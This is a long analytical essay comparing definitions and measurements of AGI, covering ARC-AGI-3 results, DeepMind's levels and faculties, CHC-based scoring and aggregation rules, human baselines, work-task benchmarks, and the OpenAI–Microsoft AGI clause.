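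The adapter score is the better evidence on whether any existing machine can learn these games as efficiently as people do, and it shows that at least one can. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it also depends on the harness, which determines what a model remembers and suits some models better than others. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but loses by 2 with the adapters. Bennett's objection to Chollet's measure, that the same program can succeed or fail depending on what surrounds it, applies here.

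The results also help assess the claim, made on the World Science Festival panel, that most recent progress came from harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose by 55 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37 points, so the harness mattered, but the new model mattered more. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent combined the two effects, because the scores came from different harnesses. Constantin also notes that even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter, far more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

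### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a sample of those skills, under unusually predictable conditions. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every level has a fixed goal, and nothing changes while the player thinks. Someone learning to run a restaurant has none of these advantages. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, noting that it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

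Critics can answer that the target moves whenever a machine reaches it. The Algorithmic Bridge asked in July, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, what would happen with ARC-AGI-4, before any model had come close to beating version 3. ARC Prize now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas instead of applying known ones.

ARC Prize replies that the series was always supposed to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* called this gap "definitionally a moving target" months before Astra, so the foundation did not invent the principle to avoid conceding defeat. But the principle does mean that the tests can show only that a system lacks some human ability, never that it has reached AGI, because a perfect score just means the designers need a new test. ARC Prize was less careful when it released its human data with the words "We do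 not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Readers could reasonably have expected the verdict to change once models beat those people. The planned focus on invention raises a further problem, because most people never produce an important new idea. If ordinary people also struggle with version 4, failing it will not show that a machine falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

Joscha Bach's objection that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet is harder to answer with these scores. Everything a model learned in training counts as priors when it starts a new game. Chollet's formula would divide by those priors, but ARC-AGI-3 is only designed to make them useless by keeping its games unfamiliar. A model could therefore match people at learning the games and still learn far less efficiently than they do over its whole history, including training.

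Some very small systems suggest that these puzzles don't always require so much data. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, using that puzzle alone, and solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. That is impressive by Chollet's measure, but CompressARC can't do anything else.

The score also leaves out computing power. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they tried, and it estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. Computing will probably get cheaper, so the dollar figures are weak evidence about intelligence. The energy gap is more relevant, but only if efficiency is meant to include energy, as Bennett thinks it should.

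### Are humans general?

Every definition that uses people as the standard of generality assumes that people are general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who would lose to a program that isn't particularly hard to write. Bats and other animals can also do things people can't, such as finding their way by echo.

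They conclude that "AGI" is a poor goal. They argue that a system that could do everything is impossible with finite resources, and that one that only matches people is not general. Chollet's definition fails their test of consistency because he accepts that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". In place of AGI they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would judge it by how fast it learns and how many kinds of task it can learn. They also expect specialised systems to beat general ones, since a system that spreads its resources over unrelated tasks has less for each.

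Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected in 2025 that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, brains are "in fact extremely general" and could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

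Each side is right about a different set of problems. If every possible problem counts equally, people are extremely narrow, but so is any machine that anyone could build. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn and would never matter to anyone. Among the tasks people face, a person who can learn to cook, drive, speak Portuguese and do the accounts is very general compared with a chess program. Majumdar's point that generality depends on the mix of tasks explains most of this disagreement.

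The example of Carlsen is weaker than it looks, because a machine that beats him at chess shows only that people are not the best possible chess players, not that the range of things they can learn is narrow.

The case for specialisation is also weaker after 2026. Astra and its rivals, which are general-purpose models, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 than the competition entries built for it. The comparison is unfair because the competition entries had to run offline on limited hardware, but general training didn't stop the larger models from doing well.

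Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing when they say that an AI need not resemble a person to be useful, and that learning speed deserves more attention than a list of existing skills. But their definition depends on what counts as "important", and people will disagree about that as much as they do about "general". Measuring learning speed also requires difficult choices. ARC Prize had to decide which actions to count, which people to use as the baseline and what a model may remember. For GPT-6 Astra, the choice about memory alone changed the score by 37 points.

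## Defining AGI by comparison with human abilities

ARC Prize compared machines with people on one kind of game. Other researchers, including Shane Legg, have tried to compare them across the whole range of mental abilities. Legg and Hutter had looked for a measure that would work equally well for a dog or a chess computer. Legg later co-wrote two proposals at Google DeepMind that use human performance as the standard.

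### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI. They found that all nine stressed generality to some degree, but some set no standard of performance. They therefore proposed rating AI systems on both, using a grid with six levels of performance and two columns for generality.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
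|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

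The examples date from September 2023, when Morris and colleagues thought language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall. They considered Competent AGI the closest level to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

A system's level depends only on what it can do. It does not have to think as people do or be conscious. Turing took the same approach, but Morris and colleagues reject his game as a test of AGI because people are easy to fool and some language models already pass versions of it. A system that could do a job still counts if the law or public opinion keeps it from being used.

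Morris and colleagues do not require physical ability either. They accept that a machine may need a body to learn some things about the world, but they see this as one route to AGI, not part of its definition. This excludes tests such as cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's, in which a machine has to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. They do require a system to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.

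The grid doesn't determine whether a borderline system is AGI, because Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or say how many of them a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people also have gaps in their abilities. A system that reaches the Competent level on 92 per cent of tasks would be AGI if the pass mark were 90 per cent, but not if it were 95. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do but a system cannot is enough to show that the system isn't AGI at a given level, which is hard to reconcile with a pass mark below 100 per cent.

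Having only two columns for generality is another weakness, because a system that handles half of all mental tasks fits neither well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives its own levels of generality.

### Ten faculties in place of one grade

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind partly supply the missing list by dividing general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

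An examiner would give a system a range of private tests for each faculty, then give a large sample of adults the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the adults the system beats in each faculty. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. One at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample.

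So far this is a plan, and the only profiles Burnell and colleagues show are of imaginary systems. They found few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build such tests.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model on its own. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software and tools around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also spoil particular tests. If a system can search the web, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers.

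### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already published scores for real systems. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They broke this definition down into separate abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which guides the design of most modern intelligence tests.

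CHC theory grew out of more than a century of giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to know many facts and do somewhat better than average on unfamiliar puzzles. Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining such correlations with a smaller number of underlying abilities, or factors. CHC theory arranges these in three layers. The top layer is the general factor *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as visual processing, and the bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow ones, such as scanning a complicated picture.

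According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. That left ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to be AGI.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
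|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
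| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | react quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not handle images or sound. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning.

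The zero for long-term memory storage means that neither model could retain what it learned from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. Developers work around it by giving the model a very long record of past work each time, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality, because they are expensive and break down on tasks that take weeks. Burnell and colleagues would be more lenient, since they judge what a system achieves, not how it does so. A machine that reliably answers questions about last month's meetings has done what the organiser wanted, even if it consults notes. But notes are less useful for remembering a skill, such as how to handle a difficult client.

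Hendrycks and colleagues still list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so no 2026 system has an official score. The ARC results suggest that the reasoning score would now be higher, because they count ARC puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning. We can infer much less from the ARC results about memory that has to last for weeks.

### Adding up an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points to get a single score, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of the ten abilities. A strength can therefore make up for a weakness. For example, a system that scores 80 out of 100 in knowledge, reasoning and vision but only 5 in memory has a higher average across those four abilities than a system that scores 50 in each. Other ways of combining the same numbers allow less compensation.

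| Rule | Calculation for the uneven system | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (80 + 80 + 80 + 5) ÷ 4 | 61 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | fourth root of 80 × 80 × 80 × 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Minimum | lowest score | 5 | 50 |

The uneven system ranks higher under the arithmetic mean but lower under the other two rules. If its memory score fell from 5 to 0, its arithmetic mean would barely change, but its geometric mean would drop from 40 to 0.

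Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean flatters uneven systems, because an ability such as memory can limit everything else a system does. The three rules belong to one family. For *n* abilities with scores from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

- When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean.
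- As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean.
- When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more heavily. The uneven system would get 17.
- As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it gives the minimum.

Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent instead of 27, and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent instead of 58 (Fourati's figure for the total).

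The exact numbers deserve little weight. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Replacing them with 1 per cent instead would more than double the result, to about 39 per cent, even though no test could distinguish these two levels of memory.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10 and 18 per cent, are closer to 24 per cent than to 58. But ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of puzzle, and a competition entry built to solve those puzzles has since scored 91 per cent. There is no reason to expect ARC-AGI-2 scores to match scores on a measure of general ability.

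The best rule for combining the scores depends on the work. If each task calls on one ability and all the abilities come up equally often, the arithmetic mean is a fair summary. If every task needs all of them, as running a long project might, the weakest ability matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The choice of rule affects how close a system seems to AGI, but not whether it meets their definition, since a system with full marks in every ability gets 100 per cent under all the rules.

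### Which humans?

"Human-level" could refer to a typical adult, a skilled worker, the best expert or humanity as a whole. Suppose a machine scores 70 out of 100 on a test of translating Portuguese contracts into English, and people have these made-up scores:

| Reference population | Human score | Does the machine match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 3 | yes |
| Median adult fluent in both languages | 60 | yes |
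| Median professional translator | 78 | no |
| Best translator | 97 | no |

The machine is the same in every row. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so outperforming people who speak no Portuguese doesn't count. They do not specify whether the skilled adults are all fluent speakers or only professionals, and here that choice determines whether the machine is rated Competent.

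If the comparison is with humanity as a whole, AGI must match the best person at each task. No individual could meet this standard, because the best translator is not also the best chemist. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject such a combination of everyone's skills, but their own standard is still demanding. Full marks represent someone who has mastered all ten areas, which they say is more than having a college degree. They gave no human scores, so nobody knows how many points an ordinary graduate would get.

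The skilled-adult standard is also higher than it sounds. An accountant who speaks one language and has never programmed would do worse than the median skilled adult at translation, coding and most other specialised work. If the list of tasks included many specialities, hardly anyone would meet the standard for Competent AGI.

Burnell and colleagues chose a broader group, a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of these people. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one in 1,024. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be one in eleven. So a machine that barely passed this test would have a more even profile than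 most of the people it was compared with.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A comparison also has to allow for mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variations that change details such as names or layout.

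On a single try, the five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, under which a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each. These models met it for 86 per cent of the groups on average, ranging from 81 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of the drop occurs because small error rates add up over sixteen answers. If errors were random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get all sixteen right only 61 per cent of the time. The models did better than that because their errors cluster on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9 per cent of the questions right at least once in four tries, and 97.5 per cent right all four times. It is therefore very consistent, but there are a few questions it almost always gets wrong, even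 when it can answer close variations of them. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, and the models made few errors on the other three questions.

Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question without calculators or other tools. These people were right 91 per cent of the time, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. Nobody gave people the variations or asked them the same question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that people are more reliable. If people's errors were random, they would get all sixteen answers right only 21 per cent of the time, though this probably underestimates them, as it does the models.

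The choice of questions also affects both the human and machine scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly, which raises the human score. They also required that at least one of several earlier models had got the question wrong, so the exam concentrates on machines' weak points.

Anyone who claims that a machine "matches humans" should therefore specify whether they mean average accuracy or getting things right every time, and what kinds of errors occur. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. People did best on the visual questions and worse on those involving logic or calculation. A company that replaced a stock clerk with a machine of equal average accuracy might get fewer arithmetic errors but more miscounted boxes.

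### Do human abilities describe machines?

This difference in errors supports an objection to using CHC theory at all. Its factors come from how scores vary between people, and machines' scores need not vary in the same way. A person who could solve calculus problems but remember nothing from yesterday would be a rare medical case, yet GPT-5 had that profile. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and machine accuracy, so the types that were hard for people tended to be easy for models. This figure is rough because the people and the models answered partly different sets of questions.

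Morris and colleagues had already warned that tests designed for people may lack construct validity for machines: they may not measure what they are named after. A machine's reaction time, for example, depends partly on its hardware and network connection. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties for this reason, while Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*. Burnell and colleagues also do not divide memory into short-term and long-term, because these are mechanisms of the human brain, but the division affects 30 of the 100 points in *A Definition of AGI*.

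Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that CHC theory is the best-tested account of human abilities. They also cite research showing that many AI capabilities improve together as developers train with more computing power. This suggests that machines may have something like a general factor, but not that their abilities divide into the same ten parts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes CHC theory from the AGI test based on it. Psychologists developed the theory without any verdict about AI in mind, which counts in its favour, but the tests, weights and pass mark were chosen later and need their own defence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting the psychologists who study it, a mistake that Hendrycks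 and colleagues avoid.

Their reply works for defining AGI but is less convincing for testing it. If AGI means the ability to do the mental work of an educated adult, then a list of what such adults can do is the right checklist, whatever happens inside the machine. But psychologists can estimate a person's broad ability from a few tasks only because people who do well on those tasks usually do well on similar ones. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on variations of it. An examiner would therefore need many more tasks to establish that a machine has an ability than to establish that a person has it.

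## Defining AGI by economic work and by contract

Comparing a machine with people ability by ability requires choosing the abilities, the tests and the pass mark. Another approach is to ask what paid work the machine can do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so the definition affected a great deal of money.

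### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that someone has to steer at every step, but OpenAI set no minimum time for working alone and no limit on human checking. It is therefore unclear whether a system would qualify if it drafted contracts for a week without help but needed a lawyer to approve each one. The plural "systems" also leaves open whether a thousand specialised programs would qualify if together they could do most valuable work but none could learn another's job. Voss and Chollet put learning at the centre of general intelligence, but the charter definition doesn't include it.

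"Outperform humans" could mean beating the typical employee, the best one, or whoever would otherwise do the job, and it could refer to quality, speed or cost. It also seems to exclude ties. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition but requires only work "at or above human level". This difference affects results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that experts preferred the work of one version of GPT-5.2 to a professional's 50 per cent of the time and called it a tie 21 per cent of the time. That version therefore scores 50 per cent if it has to outperform people and 71 per cent if it only has to equal them.

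"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest phrase to apply, because "most" could refer to jobs or to pay. An economy might have 60 manual workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 office workers who earn $80,000. A system that outperformed every office worker but no manual worker would cover 40 per cent of the jobs but 64 per cent of the pay.

Whether a system counts as AGI under this definition also depends on when the list of jobs is drawn up. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machinery now does much of that work better than they did. People moved to other jobs, so the list of valuable work changed. If the list drops every job that machines take over, machines might never do "most" of the work on it.

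OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that gives brilliant advice but never acts on its own could meet this definition and still fail the charter's.

### The employment test, powerful AI and transformative AI

The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar standard in 2005, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace Turing's game with an "employment test", in which programs have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The test would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably, without having to outperform people. Nilsson also wanted researchers to build systems that people could teach new jobs, instead of a separate program for each job.

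Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes about "powerful AI" instead. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which requires a system to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. This is a much higher standard than the charter's, since a system can outperform most bookkeepers without being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Amodei imagines millions of copies running at once, like a "country of geniuses in a data center". Fortune (2026) reported in January that he thought such systems might arrive within one to two years.

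The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effect on the world rather than by its abilities. Karnofsky introduced it in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, to guide the grants of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, even if it lacks many human abilities.

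Three years later, Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most readers misunderstood this definition. Many writers were already calling AI "transformative" because of its effects on business. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that such effects, and even authoritarian governments' ability to suppress dissent through mass surveillance, fall far short of an industrial revolution.

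Two imaginary systems show how far these definitions diverge.

| Definition | Does every office job slightly better than the usual employee, but governments ban its use | Designs cheap fusion reactors that remake the economy, but can do nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI, if office work is "most" valuable work | not AGI |
| Employment test | passes for office jobs | fails almost every job |
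| Powerful AI | no | no |
| Transformative AI | no | yes |

### Testing machines on paid work

Several groups have built benchmarks from the kind of work people are paid to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience devised from their own occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects supplied by freelancers who had already sold them to clients, such as a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds.

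*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether an agent can carry out a business process across several simulated applications, such as an inbox, a calendar and a customer database, while following company policy. Some of the records are irrelevant or misleading. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which more than 250 industry experts helped develop, covers long professional tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or analysing the survival of cancer patients.

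| Benchmark | Size | What counts as success | A leading result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, averaging 7 hours for a professional | experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's, or call it a tie | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, February |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, averaging 29 hours | human judges find the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, mid-year |
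| AutomationBench | 600 public tasks | the right data end up in the right systems | 41.4%, GPT-6 Astra, September |
| Agents' Last Exam, version 1.1 | 122 public tasks | the agent completes the whole task | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn |

GDPval comes closest to the charter definition, because it covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. But OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra included no GDPval score, as EconoTimes pointed out in an October 2026 article on the model's test results.

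The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which gives models Elo ratings like those of chess players. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1,861 for Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists about 1,760 for Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point gap means a judge should prefer the higher-rated model's work about 64 per cent of the time. The ratings compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether either model outperforms a professional.

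Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly from a very low start. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later, Fable 5 succeeded on 38. Some of this gain may come from the harness, because the centre gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise their work.

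AutomationBench scores rose even faster in 2026. Shepard and Salimans found that the best models scored below 10 per cent in April. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 18.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, and 41.4 per cent for Astra in September.

The average pass rate on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam was below 1 per cent in June. The later results in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* cover a different set of tasks, so they don't measure progress on that tier. The later scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9 per cent of the tasks but scored 77.4 per cent with partial credit. Astra completed 42.6 per cent. OpenAI had reported 59.3 per cent for Astra at its launch, without explaining the scoring rule or the version of the test.

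All four benchmarks leave out physical work. A system could score 100 per cent on all four and still be unable to mend a roof or lift a patient out of bed. Whether that matters for the charter definition again depends on whether "most" refers to jobs or to pay.

### Why doing tasks is not the same as doing a job

OpenAI has also built internal tests from real tasks in AI research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3 per cent on a test of debugging research systems, up from 50 per cent for GPT-5.5. Sol scored 61.1 per cent on another research test, KernelGen 1P, but 9.69 per cent on a third, NanoGPT. Researchers do many kinds of task, so a good score on one does not mean a model could do the job.

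Even on tasks that suit an agent, its success rate does not equal the share of labour it saves, because someone has to check which results are good. Suppose an agent succeeds 74 per cent of the time at a report that takes an employee seven hours. If the employee spends an hour checking the agent's report and rewrites it from scratch when it is bad, the average time falls to 1 + 0.26 × 7, or about 2.8 hours. The employer saves about 4.2 hours per report but still needs somebody who can write it.

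If the success rate is 15.8 per cent and the project takes 29 hours, as on the Remote Labor Index, then with three hours of checking the average time per project is 3 + 0.842 × 29, or 27.4 hours. If checking takes more than about four and a half hours, using the agent wastes time. Failed work is often partly usable, so real savings may be larger.

Jobs also include work that these benchmarks omit. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets one complete set of instructions and all the files it needs, then hands in its work once. An account manager has to find out what the client wants, notice that last year's price list is out of date, and respond when the client has second thoughts. Brand and Burnham therefore expect agents with high scores to change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as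 programmers already do.

In a survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, according to Sarma and colleagues. They explain the later date by saying that full automation requires deployment as well as ability. However, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people react to the two wordings. A forecast about economic AGI can therefore shift by decades depending on whether the question mentions tasks or occupations.

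Counting lost jobs would be a poor way to measure what machines can do. Employers can replace people with machines that would fail these tests. For example, a café owner who used to pay a designer $600 for a logo may accept a worse one that costs almost nothing. Conversely, a law may keep a person employed by requiring a human signature on work that a machine does perfectly.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

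OpenAI and Microsoft first made AGI part of a financial agreement in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive wordings. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It later said on its website that its licences to Microsoft did not cover AGI, and that its own board would decide when it had reached AGI as defined in its charter. OpenAI could therefore cut off Microsoft's access to new technology through its own interpretation of an imprecise definition.

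A 2023 agreement contained a more precise test. The news site The Information, quoted by Willison, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but someone would still have to judge what a system was able to earn.

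But profit depends on much more than intelligence. A narrow program that placed advertisements extremely well might meet the profit threshold, and a machine that could do any job might miss it if competitors sold similar machines cheaply. The threshold makes more sense as a way to protect investors than as a definition of AGI.

OpenAI announced in October 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The two companies had opposite interests in the verdict, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would stop once the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

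Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's share of revenue to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030 regardless of technological progress, at the same percentage but with a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
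| Microsoft's exclusive rights | until AGI | ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |

The April agreement also ended Microsoft's revenue payments to OpenAI and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company. Its main change to the AGI clause was to replace an uncertain event with fixed dates and a cap. Microsoft's licence did not get longer, and since October it had already covered models built after AGI.

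The announcement does not mention AGI, and both Willison and The Verge concluded that the clause no longer had any effect. They are clearly right about the payments and the exclusive rights, but the research rights are less certain because the announcement leaves them out. That same month, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at Astra's launch in September (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026), the payments no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

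### Whose interests economic definitions serve

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender had criticised such definitions a year earlier. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit "the economic arrangements" of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement, and they cite the charter and the $100 billion threshold as examples. They think the vague promise of AGI helps companies attract investment and public money, avoid regulation, and distract from social problems that a computer program won't solve. They recommend asking anyone who promises AGI which problems that person wants to cover up.

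The history of the clause supports part of this criticism. The reported threshold matched what investors could claim, and the companies dropped AGI from the payment terms because they wanted more certainty, not because they had discovered something about intelligence. But a definition can serve someone's interests and still be testable. Whether profits reach $100 billion doesn't depend on who chose the number. The charter definition is vaguer and so easier to exploit, but OpenAI could make it much more precise by specifying the occupations, the human comparison group and the amount of supervision allowed.

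Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words. This was already a weak argument against economic definitions, which concern what work a system does rather than how it does it. It is weaker now that the same model can prepare a sales quote, update a customer database and design a ring, even if a jeweller would still reject the design.

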